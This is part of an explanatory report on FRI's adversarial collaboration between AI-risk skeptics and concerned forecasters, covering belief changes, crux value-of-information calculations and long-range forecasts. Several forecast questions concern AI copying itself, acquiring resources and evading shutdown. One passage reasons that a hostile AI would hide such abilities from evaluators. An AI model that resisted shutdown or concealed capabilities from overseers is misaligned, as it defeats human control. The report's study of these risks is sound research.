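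The gap between the medians narrowed from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The concerned median went from 250 times the skeptics' median to about 167 times. It isn't clear that the skeptics as a group became more worried, since their median rose slightly but their mean fell. The mean fell because the two skeptics with the highest estimates lowered them, from 3% to 2% and from 1.5% to 1%.

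The medians also don't show how much people on the same side disagreed. By the end, the least worried member of the concerned group put the risk at 2.4%, close to the most worried skeptic's 2%. That skeptic's estimate was 20,000 times the lowest in the skeptic group.

FRI also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant said 32%, and the median skeptic said 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer together than those for existential catastrophe. They were closer as a ratio, but the gap in percentage points was larger, at 31. The skeptics thought mass death from AI was about eight times as likely as existential catastrophe, so part of their optimism came from believing that enough people would survive to rebuild. The rest of the disagreement was about whether AI would cause a disaster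 on that scale.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum summary of the study, posted in March 2024, objected that the definition of existential catastrophe was too narrow. The commenter expected AI systems that seized control to keep the economy growing and some humans alive, and estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from an AI takeover. FRI replied that it had wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's but could not find a satisfactory way to specify the loss of humanity's long-term potential. Its concerned advisers had thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The forecasts suggest that this was roughly true for the people in the study, who still gave a median of 20%, but it may not be for everyone in the AI safety field.

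### Why people changed their numbers

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, five kept them the same and none raised them. The reasons people gave suggest that the skeptics' arguments did not persuade them, even though the estimates moved toward the skeptics' view.

Three of the six attributed their lower estimates to the public and political response to AI that spring. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March, and governments were beginning to discuss regulation. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because slowing down AI research now seemed more feasible. This participant mentioned a public statement on AI risk that many leading figures in the field had just signed. Another went from 25% to 20% because people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, something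 the project may have encouraged participants to do.

These three account for most of the group's movement. The median of 11 forecasts is the sixth-highest, which came from the same person before and after, the one who went from 25% to 20%. If the three had kept their original estimates, the median would have stayed at 25%. Their changes also account for about 3.5 of the 5 points by which the mean fell.

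The other three had different reasons. One lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after seeing evidence that early humans had driven fewer related species to extinction than the participant had assumed. Another went from 4% to 2.4% without explanation. The last went from 65% to 55% and did credit the forum discussions and forecasting exercises, which had drawn attention to scenarios where AI takes over but humanity survives. Giving more weight to such scenarios lowers an estimate of existential catastrophe as FRI defined it, but the participant may have been as worried about losing control of AI as before.

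Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected the typing error and one made no change. Some of the increases came from taking the concerned view more seriously. One skeptic went from 0.4% to 1.1%, the largest increase in percentage points, after thinking about a dangerous period in which AI systems were gaining power over people but were not yet clearly superior. Another raised an estimate after discussing instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. This skeptic later dropped to 2%, below the original estimate, partly because regulation and growing secrecy seemed likely to slow AI down. News about regulation also lowered estimates in the concerned group.

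Other changes had more to do with the difficulty of estimating such a small probability. One skeptic had started at one in 100 million. On a call, this person realised that events over the next seven years had perhaps a 50% chance of changing the forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. A consistent forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so an estimate that is expected to rise is already too low. The skeptic raised the forecast tenfold and later settled on one in a million, "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Another doubled a forecast simply because most other people's were higher.

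The change in the skeptics' median, from 0.10% to 0.12%, is therefore hard to interpret. The arguments affected some people, but the effects were small and went in both directions.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end of the project, FRI asked everyone to name the three best arguments on each side. The researchers sorted the answers by theme and compared the arguments each group gave for its own view with those the other group gave for that view.

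The lists were similar. The concerned group's arguments for its own position fell into six themes, five of which also appeared in the skeptics' summary. Some skeptics imitated their opponents well. One, whom FRI calls Blake, wrote in the concerned group's voice and complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

A reader of the forum summary noticed that the missing theme was the first on the concerned group's own list, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. This is almost a mirror image of the skeptics' main argument, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. At least one skeptic, Blake, had heard the concerned group's argument from a concerned participant on a call. The concerned group's summary of the skeptics' arguments also had gaps, with only four themes compared with six in the skeptics' own arguments. It had no separate entry for the lack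 of evidence that AI systems would want to harm people, or for the claim that 2100 is too soon, though individual answers touched on both. Each participant could name at most three arguments, so some people may have left out arguments they understood but found weak.

The survey was an undemanding test. One skeptic summarized the alignment problem only as "unsolved/unsolvable", but a concerned participant describing their own side's view also wrote little more than that alignment is hard for many reasons. Short answers like these show that people knew the main points of the debate, but not whether they could explain why alignment might be hard or identify the good objections to that view.

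FRI also judged the match between the lists itself and never asked participants directly whether the other side had understood them. In a stricter test, people would try to pick out their own side's real arguments from a mix that included imitations.

FRI asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group in general. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants commented that the other group had misunderstood their arguments or got facts wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that some misunderstanding may have remained, and that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. They still think misunderstanding is unlikely to have been the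 main cause of the disagreement.

### How strong the evidence is

The 2024 report is inconsistent about how strong the study's evidence is against the critics' explanations, which were too little engagement, the wrong experts and mutual misunderstanding. Its summary calls the evidence "moderate", but its conclusion calls it "strong". "Moderate" seems right for the claim that the skeptics had not spent enough time on the arguments. The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. The team also published an article on the collaboration in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

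The skeptics had 80 hours, reading chosen by people who took the danger seriously, and opponents selected for their ability to explain it, but their median hardly changed. None of them ended up much more worried, as at least a few should have if a lack of time had been the main obstacle in 2022.

However, FRI had chosen these participants because they were skeptical. They had already spent months in a tournament where others argued that AI was dangerous, and had still given estimates below 1%. Commenters on the forum summary disagreed about how much this mattered. One, a superforecaster who had taken part in the tournament but not the collaboration, thought the concerned group's failure to convince careful people with good records was a very bad sign for its arguments. A participant in the collaboration replied that failing to convince superforecasters picked for their disagreement is very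 different from failing to convince ones picked at random. One of the two domain experts in the skeptic group thought the result was still informative, because skeptics could easily have started low and then raised their estimates by a few points as they found flaws in their earlier thinking.

The superforecaster answered by combining the two studies. A fairly ordinary group of superforecasters heard the arguments in poor conditions in 2022, a more skeptical group heard them in better conditions in 2023, and both barely changed their views. It is reasonable to guess that ordinary superforecasters would also have kept their views in better conditions, but nobody has tested this. The 2022 group included people who were less sure of their views, whom a good debate would be most likely to influence.

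There is less evidence about whether the concerned group had engaged enough with skeptical arguments. The median member spent 31 hours on the project, close to the minimum FRI had asked for, and heard the skeptical case mainly from the 11 people on the other side. Many of the concerned members probably needed less preparation because they worked on the subject. But McCluskey's admission was about people who knew the arguments for concern well and had rarely had to defend them to outsiders, and 31 hours may not be enough to change that.

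The project had no control group, which makes it hard to tell what effect the debate had. A group of similar people could have given forecasts in April and again at the end of May without debating, while seeing the same news about GPT-4, regulation and warnings from prominent researchers. If the concerned people in that group had also gone from 25% to 20%, the debate would have had no visible effect. If they had stayed at 25%, the debate might have caused some of the participants' change, whatever they said themselves, because people are not always good at identifying what changed their minds. Among the skeptics, the news may have hidden an effect of the debate. One skeptic cited the worries of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, as a reason for a higher estimate, and another cited regulation as a reason for a lower one.

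The sample is small, but it is enough to show that these 22 people still disagreed, because every member of the concerned group gave a higher final risk estimate than every skeptic. But each group had only 11 people, chosen for their views and their manner, so the results cannot show how most superforecasters or most AI safety researchers would respond to the same eight weeks.

Karger still rejects poor engagement as the explanation for the disagreement, though he told his interviewer, Rodriguez, that readers should look at the arguments and judge for themselves. He asked whether critics believe the two sides would have agreed after 1,000 hours, and said there was no evidence that they would. There is also no evidence that they would have kept disagreeing. FRI suggests next trying longer projects, in-person meetings and smaller groups of people who work well together.

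*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations, found that about 34% reported a change in belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave an answer that the researchers classed as complicated. FRI's participants look fairly flexible by comparison, since 15 of the 22 changed their estimates for some reason other than a typing error, though often by very little. But academics in such projects can usually run an experiment and react to the result, while FRI's participants had only each other's arguments and two months of news. Rosenberg and colleagues say it may not be surprising that people with such different starting points changed so little, because discussion alone gave them little new evidence about what AI will do. So FRI also asked them how they would react to particular kinds of evidence that might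 appear by 2030.

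## Conditional forecasts: which events by 2030 would change minds

Two people may disagree about AI in 2100 because they expect different things to happen in the next few years. Suppose one expects AI to start improving itself by 2030 and the other doesn't, but both think this would put humanity in grave danger. Most of their disagreement would disappear once they knew whether it had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues examined how much of the gap between the skeptics and the concerned group came from disagreements of this kind, and found that little of it did. Learning the answer to one of the study's best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

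### How 250 ideas became 37 questions

The participants and FRI's staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes on the forum and during the video calls. They also considered suggestions from AI experts whom FRI was interviewing for another study. Every two weeks, FRI picked about 11 of the most promising ideas, turned them into precise questions, and asked everyone for "flash" forecasts, spending about ten minutes on each question. This produced 33 questions.

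Forecasters spent about an hour on each of four more questions and gave fuller written reasons. The questions were about dangerous abilities in AI models, a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI, US regulation, and explosive economic growth. Three of the four came directly from flash questions. The growth question extended to 2070 and all the others to 2030.

For every question, participants gave three probabilities. P(U) was their estimate of the "ultimate question", whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. P(C) was the chance that the crux event would happen, and P(U | C) was their estimate of the ultimate question if it did. FRI calculated what they should believe if the event did not happen:

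P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] ÷ [1 − P(C)]

In an example from *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public archive of the study's data and code, a skeptic with the alias Eve put the risk from AI at 3%. Eve gave a 15% chance that AI-assisted cyberattacks would become common and a cyberattack would injure or kill at least 100 people, and would still put the risk at 3% if that happened. By the formula, Eve's estimate would also be 3% if it didn't happen, so the question had no value as a crux for Eve.

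### Value of information

FRI measured how much a question mattered to one person by its value of information (VOI), which is the change the person should expect in their own estimate. A question scores highly if its answer is uncertain and would make a big difference. The size of a change from an old estimate q to a new estimate p is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = p × log₁₀(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₁₀[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

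This is how much better a person's logarithmic score would be, on average, if they used p instead of q and p was right. VOI averages the change over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D[P(U | C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U | not C), P(U)]

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. Alice thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise the estimate to 28% if that happened. The estimate if it didn't happen must then be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65, or 15.7%. The divergence from the original 20% is 0.0080 if the event happens and 0.0027 if it doesn't. Weighting each divergence by its probability gives a VOI of 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

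That number is hard to interpret by itself, so FRI compared it with the VOI of a perfect oracle, which would tell Alice whether the catastrophe will happen. She has a 20% chance of hearing yes and an 80% chance of hearing no, so the oracle's VOI is 0.2 × log₁₀(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log₁₀(1/0.8), or 0.217. The crux's VOI is 2.08% of that, which means Alice should expect learning the answer to remove about 2% of her uncertainty about the catastrophe.

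The choice between the raw value and the percentage matters a lot when comparing the two groups. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the raw divergence is still almost nine times larger for the second change. The first is larger only as a share of the maximum, which is the value of the oracle (4.9% against 0.8%). The percentages below are therefore all shares of the maximum.

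### What the two groups expected, and what it would mean to them

The table gives the median forecasts for ten of the questions. "Risk" means the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
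| The computing power needed for the best performance in a major area of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 32% / 23.1% | 2% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
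| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI, acting on its own, changes or heavily influences a democratic election | 2% | 20% / 20.9% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.10% |
| International agreements pause AI development for six months | 5% | 9% / 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
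| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |

Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person's beliefs. The rows show that different events would change the two groups' forecasts. Many skeptics thought killing everyone would be too hard for AI, so they would worry more if superforecasters became confident that technology capable of it was coming. This would not change the median concerned participant's estimate. Both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance, but it would almost remove the concerned group's worry and leave the median skeptic's estimate unchanged.

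Some large disagreements about the near future turned out to be irrelevant. The concerned group thought the US would very probably require testing of AI systems, and the skeptics thought it very probably would not, but the median member of each group gave the answer no value. Five other questions also had no value to either median:

- whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year
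- whether AI would write published review articles and top-ten apps by itself
- whether Democrats and Republicans would come to differ sharply on the importance of AI
- whether researchers would publish four demonstrations of instrumental convergence, in which AI systems seek things like resources whatever their final goals
- whether scientists in other fields would agree that most intelligent agents behave this way

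The result on economic growth surprised FRI because growth comes up so often in public debates about AI. Participants explained that 4% growth was not very different from growth in some past decades and that they saw no clear link between growth and danger. The two questions on instrumental convergence may have scored badly because of their wording. Both groups considered the idea important, but two participants would learn little from a few more demonstrations of it. Ume, who was in the concerned group, thought they would be easy to produce, and Gus, a skeptic, had already reviewed a paper claiming to have one.

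The most valuable question to the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum, was whether world output would exceed its previous peak by 15% in a single year before 2070. The group gave this a median chance of 43%, while the skeptics gave it 2%. Participants disagreed about whether such growth would be good or bad news. Ten of the 22 would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their estimates. Vincent, a concerned participant, would raise the estimate to 60%, because AI that could transform the economy would probably also be capable of destroying the world. Stella, also in the concerned group, would go down to 1%. The question excluded output from AI that humans did not control, so Stella took a yes to mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

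### Alarming and reassuring events

VOI gives little weight to an event that a person thinks will almost certainly not happen, however much it would change their mind. FRI therefore also looked for "red flags" and "green flags", events that would greatly raise or lower someone's estimate if they occurred.

The skeptics would become more worried if AI did something they thought it could not do, or that society would not allow. Their median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would rise from about 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size, and to 1% if it swung an election by itself. Anything that slowed AI down would slightly reassure them, since many expected it to become very powerful eventually, but too late to cause a catastrophe by then. If worldwide corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, the median skeptic would halve their estimate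 to 0.05%.

War between major powers was the concerned group's clearest red flag. Their green flags included a solution to alignment, a six-month pause, and a language model that would never describe violence, whatever anyone typed, while remaining good at other tasks. Such a model would lower the group's median forecast to 8%. Several participants explained that they cared little about the violent text itself. The question required a theoretical argument for why the safeguard would always work, and providing one would take a far better understanding of language models than researchers had in 2023.

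### The limits of what a skeptic can expect to learn

No question was worth much to the skeptics, partly because their estimates were already so low that a large increase had to be unlikely. A consistent forecaster's possible later estimates, weighted by likelihood, must average out to today's estimate. Suppose a forecaster is at 0.1% today, and let q be the chance that they will be at 1% or higher in 2030. Those cases contribute at least q × 1% to the average, so q cannot be more than 10%. It can be that high only if the estimate would fall to zero in every other case.

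The limit is much looser in the other direction. Someone who puts the risk at 25% could consistently see up to about a 76% chance that their estimate will fall to 1% or below by 2030, as long as they expected to become certain of catastrophe otherwise. A skeptic's view that nothing is likely to change their mind much therefore follows from their initial confidence and isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness, so critics have to argue that the confidence itself is unjustified.

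The limit applies only to what skeptics expect, and they may change their minds more than that if they are wrong about which events are likely. FRI recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's probability for each event but the skeptics' own reactions to it. The question about replication and shutdown then rose about 120-fold in value and moved from eighth to second place among the skeptics' cruxes.

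### Value of discrimination

A question can matter to two people without bringing them any closer. To find questions that would, FRI used the value of discrimination (VOD), which compares how much two people disagree now with how much they should expect to disagree after learning the answer. It measures the disagreement between estimates a and b by adding the divergences in both directions:

J(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

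VOD = J now − [w × J if yes + (1 − w) × J if no]

Here w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux. A positive VOD means they should expect to agree more, and a negative one means less.

The best question on this measure was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would find that leading AI models could replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". FRI illustrated the measure with the calculation for Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant, because this question had a typical effect on their disagreement.

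| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

To find w, FRI converted the two probabilities for the crux into odds and took their geometric mean. Blake's 15% converts to odds of 0.176, and Yael's 31.5% to odds of 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which is a probability of 22.17%. The expected disagreement is then 0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401, or 0.466, which is 5.35% less than the current 0.493.

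Rosenberg and colleagues restate this as a gap shrinking from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. They got 21.48 by taking 5.35% off 22.7, but the 5.35%, widely quoted as "5% of the disagreement", is a reduction in divergence, which is not proportional to the gap in points. Averaging the gaps directly, with the same weights, gives a slightly larger gap of 21.7 points, a reduction of about 4.6%.

The expected narrowing of the gap between Yael and Blake comes from the more likely case, in which evaluators find none of the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030 and Yael becomes less worried. If evaluators did find them, Yael's estimate would rise much more than Blake's and the gap would grow.

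The expected narrowing also depends on using Blake's view of the odds. With Yael's own 31.5% in place of the compromise, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, while with Blake's 15% it is 20.9. This is a general feature of such questions, because people with consistent beliefs don't expect their own estimates to move in a particular direction. Learning whether an event happens can therefore be expected to narrow the gap between two people, in percentage points, only if they disagree about how likely the event is. Flint, a skeptic, gave the METR finding a 1% chance and Riley, a concerned participant, gave it 55%, and for this pair the question would remove 23% of the divergence.

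This question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions. The next best question, whether AI would write and release improved AI software without being asked, ranked first for only seven pairs. A 100-fold fall within one month in the computing power needed for top performance was also a fairly good crux, because almost everyone took it as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself.

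Even on the METR question, people in the same group read the evidence differently. Two skeptics would raise their estimates to 5%, one from 0.5% and the other from 0.02%. Another skeptic, James, thought the abilities might be present "only barely" and that the discovery would lead people to work harder on safety. Five concerned participants would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points, but Ume would drop from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a system found to have these abilities would probably be on humanity's side, because sensible people would not give a dangerous system the chance to show them in a fairly open environment, and a clever system with bad intentions would not reveal them.

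### Whose change of mind would count

Apart from the question about growth up to 2070, each group's most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk at 5% or more when asked again in 2030. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say they had halved their estimates.

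The superforecaster question was worth 1.15% of the maximum to the median skeptic and 0.43% to the median concerned participant. The researcher question was worth 2.43% to the concerned group and nothing to the skeptics. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered it would not change their estimates at all. Gus explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if their arguments were not convincing now, a later change of mind on their part might not be either.

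Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants planned to simply follow their peers. They think it more likely that participants expected their peers to change their views only in response to important new evidence. On this reading, each group trusted its own side more than the other to recognise good evidence.

The comparison may understate how open the skeptics were, however. A skeptic's estimate could rise a lot in response to the superforecaster question, which was about people becoming more worried, but the researcher question was about people becoming less worried, and an estimate of 0.1% can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Even a skeptic who would halve their estimate in response would get only about 0.06% of the maximum value from the researcher question, assuming the median skeptic's 3% chance that the event would happen. A fairer test would have asked how skeptics would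 react if well-known alignment researchers, or AI researchers outside the safety field, became much more worried.

The researcher question would also widen the gap more than any other question. FRI showed this with another pair, Riley and Claire. Riley put the risk at 30% and gave the researchers a 20% chance of halving their estimates. If they did, Riley's estimate would fall to 15%, and if they didn't, it would rise to 33.8%. Claire, a skeptic who put the risk at 0.0000001%, gave the researchers a 1% chance of halving theirs and would keep the same estimate either way.

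The compromise between 20% and 1% is 4.8%, so the calculation gives almost all the weight to the case in which the researchers do not change their minds and Riley becomes more worried. The divergence between the two then grows by 10.3%, and the expected gap grows from 30 to about 32.9 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues give 33.1 because they again apply the percentage change in divergence to the gap. Claire's estimate appears to be the typing error that a skeptic later corrected to 0.0001%, but the correction barely changes the result.

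Riley doesn't expect the gap to widen, forecasting that the average gap afterwards will still be 30 points. It widens only if Claire is more accurate about what the researchers will do, in which case the good news Riley is counting on probably won't come.

Both groups cared about at least one kind of evidence. When VOI is measured as a share of the maximum, the METR question ranks second for the skeptics, at 0.90%, and among the best for the concerned group, at 1.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the two groups' top cruxes did not overlap, except that each group looked to its own peers. That is true when the questions are ranked by raw VOI.

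### How far to trust these forecasts

Participants answered, twice and in almost the same words, a question about whether by 2030 AI would cause a disaster that killed 10,000 people or did $1 billion of damage, and then, within three years, a second that killed 100,000 or did $10 billion of damage. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median estimate of existential risk after two such disasters was 37%, which made this one of their strongest red flags. In the one-hour version, it was 17%, lower than their estimate without the disasters.

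FRI had clarified in the meantime that the question covered harm AI made possible as well as harm it caused on its own, which may explain some of the change. The lower figure is also reasonable, since a world that has survived two such warnings may take the danger seriously. But individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%, so respondents disagreed widely even after an hour's thought.

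The results were even odder for a pair of questions about 12 ideas for US AI policy published by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. In a flash question, the median skeptic gave a 15% chance that at least four of them would be in force by 2030. In the one-hour version, which required at least five, the median skeptic said 50%. A harder target should normally be less likely, though slightly different deadlines and wording, or news about regulation during the project, could account for part of the difference. The concerned group's median fell from 65% to 36%, leaving it below the skeptics' median. The flash version was one of the most divisive questions in the study, but the one-hour version hardly affected the disagreement.

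Participants were not very reliable at predicting what would change their own minds. Most of the concerned group did not expect new policies to change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because governments and the public were starting to respond to AI.

FRI discarded only 13 of the 647 sets of answers, six because the three probabilities could not all be true and seven because they implied that the risk without the event was exactly 0% or 100%. But four of the 13 were for the question about superforecasters changing their minds, the skeptics' best crux. That is a noticeable loss because each group had at most 11 people.

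FRI also tested the rankings by drawing many random samples from its participants, to imitate rerunning the study with similar people. The concerned group's top two questions, on explosive growth and on alignment researchers, nearly always stayed near the top. The superforecaster question beat each of the skeptics' other questions in about 75% of the samples. Much of the order lower down was noise. When FRI took each person's best question, the median value was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics. These are among the study's more encouraging figures, but noise tends to inflate them because each person's best question is the highest of up to 37 noisy estimates.

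A more serious problem is that nobody can score P(U | C) in time. In 2030, researchers will be able to check whether the crux events happened and whether participants changed their estimates as they said they would. That would show how well participants predicted their own reactions, but not whether those reactions were correct.

A conditional forecast is also easy to mistake for a causal claim. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of a forecast that the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. The forecast might be right only because a bad economy helps them win. Similarly, a participant might become more worried if the US passed strict AI laws, even while thinking the laws would help, because they expect Congress to pass them only after something frightening has happened. Most participants seem to have reasoned like this, so their answers don't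 show which policies would reduce the risk.

Little research has measured how accurate people are at conditional forecasting. Some evidence about its difficulty comes from AI systems, which now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. According to Alexander, they did significantly worse when FRI tested them on conditional questions about a year ago, apparently because they did not fully grasp the idea. FRI is preparing a new benchmark and has found a way to observe the outcomes that are normally missing, at least in the toy world of Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can replay the game from the same saved position with one thing changed to see what would have happened otherwise.

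### The Conditional Trees study

The collaboration's participants may have missed the best questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a more systematic search. Between May 2022 and October 2023, FRI interviewed 21 experts, most of them specialists in AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. It asked them to describe a path towards human extinction from AI by 2100, including events along the way that would change their estimates, and promised $1,000 to those whose ideas led to the most valuable questions. FRI's staff then wrote 75 questions with precise rules for settling them.

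Eight superforecasters from the collaboration spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. FRI used these quick answers, along with rankings by people who knew the experts' views well, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question on the list, and 11 concerned experts answered a few each. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

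Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The highest-scoring question, at 6.3% of the maximum, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. The best question for 2030, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would deprive many people of basic freedoms, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for more than a year or preventing 5% of its citizens from voting in a national election. The best popular question scored 0.28%.

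The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the interview questions. The same eight superforecasters had helped select most of them, while FRI chose the popular questions by how many people had answered them. Users of forecasting sites are mostly interested in events for their own sake, and nobody had designed the popular questions to be informative about extinction. It is still useful to know that the questions that attract the most forecasters reveal so little about the risk.

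McCaslin and colleagues report means, while the collaboration's figures are medians, so the 3.6% and 6.3% do not show that this method found much better cruxes than the collaboration, where the skeptics' best question scored 1.15%. A single strongly positive opinion can raise a mean, and McCaslin and colleagues say that this happened with the question about lost freedoms. For every question, at least one person learned little or nothing from the answer.

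The study gives another reason to be wary of quick forecasts. FRI had originally left the top-ranked question, about deaths and an ineffectual response, off the shorter list. FRI also removed near-duplicates, so it may have dropped this question because it resembled another.

McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence that superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about alignment. This fits the pattern in the collaboration, although the samples were tiny and the same superforecasters took part in both studies. But both groups ranked the question about lost freedoms first among those for 2030, so there was some hope of finding shared cruxes. FRI has since invited the public to continue the search through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series in which anyone can forecast human extinction from AI, four of the most informative earlier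 events, and how each event would change the risk.

All of these exercises gave everyone the same list of events. The essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* objects that people who disagree often see the world differently, so a crux that makes sense in one person's picture of the future may not fit into another's. It suggests putting one's own probabilities into the structure of someone else's reasoning to see where the results differ. We can't tell from the collaboration's numbers how the two sides' pictures of the future differed, but the participants' written explanations give some idea.

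## The reasons each group gave, and their forecasts for the next thousand years

The skeptics, like the concerned participants, thought that someone would likely develop powerful AI by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains. In a survey that one of the participants suggested, the median skeptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

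The survey also asked about three severe outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years: human extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and a fall in well-being below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The median country had recently scored about 5.7 on that scale. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these outcomes by 3023, and the skeptics gave 30%. These forecasts were much closer than the groups' estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100, which differed by a factor of more than 100.

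### When they expected it to happen

| When one of the severe outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within the thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The 40% and 30% come from subtracting the last row from 100%. Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't have to add up. The skeptics' chances for the three periods total almost 40%.

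The concerned group placed about nine-tenths of the danger before 2100, and the skeptics about a fifth. Pascal, a concerned participant, guessed that the concerned group saw this century as unusually dangerous, while the skeptics expected a fairly constant risk over the next few centuries. The skeptics' forecasts roughly match that guess up to 2200, but they imply that the yearly risk then falls to about a fifth of its 22nd-century level.

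FRI also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum summary found these dates hard to interpret because it was unclear whether it would count if people chose to follow AI advisers that served them well, or gradually merged with AI. FRI agreed that the question was flawed, and some participants said they would not necessarily see displacement as bad. But this ambiguity is unlikely to explain a difference of 405 years.

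### What the thousand-year agreement hides

The survey broke down the outcomes by type, but only up to 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| The population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
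| Well-being falls below 4, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being falls below 4, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
| People use powerful AI widely, and well-being is between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| People use powerful AI widely, and well-being is above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists, but few people use it | 4% | 20.4% |

The first six rows are the severe outcomes. Extinction makes up about two-thirds of the total probability the concerned group gave these outcomes, but less than 1% of the skeptics' total. Most of the skeptics' total is for worlds in which people survive but live badly, for example under a dictatorship that uses AI to watch everyone. These shares are approximate because they come from adding medians, but the difference between the groups is too large for that to matter much.

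For the period up to 2100, the two groups mostly worried about different things, and combining those worries in one category makes the groups' views look more alike than they were. The policies needed to prevent a surveillance state would differ from those needed to prevent AI from killing everyone.

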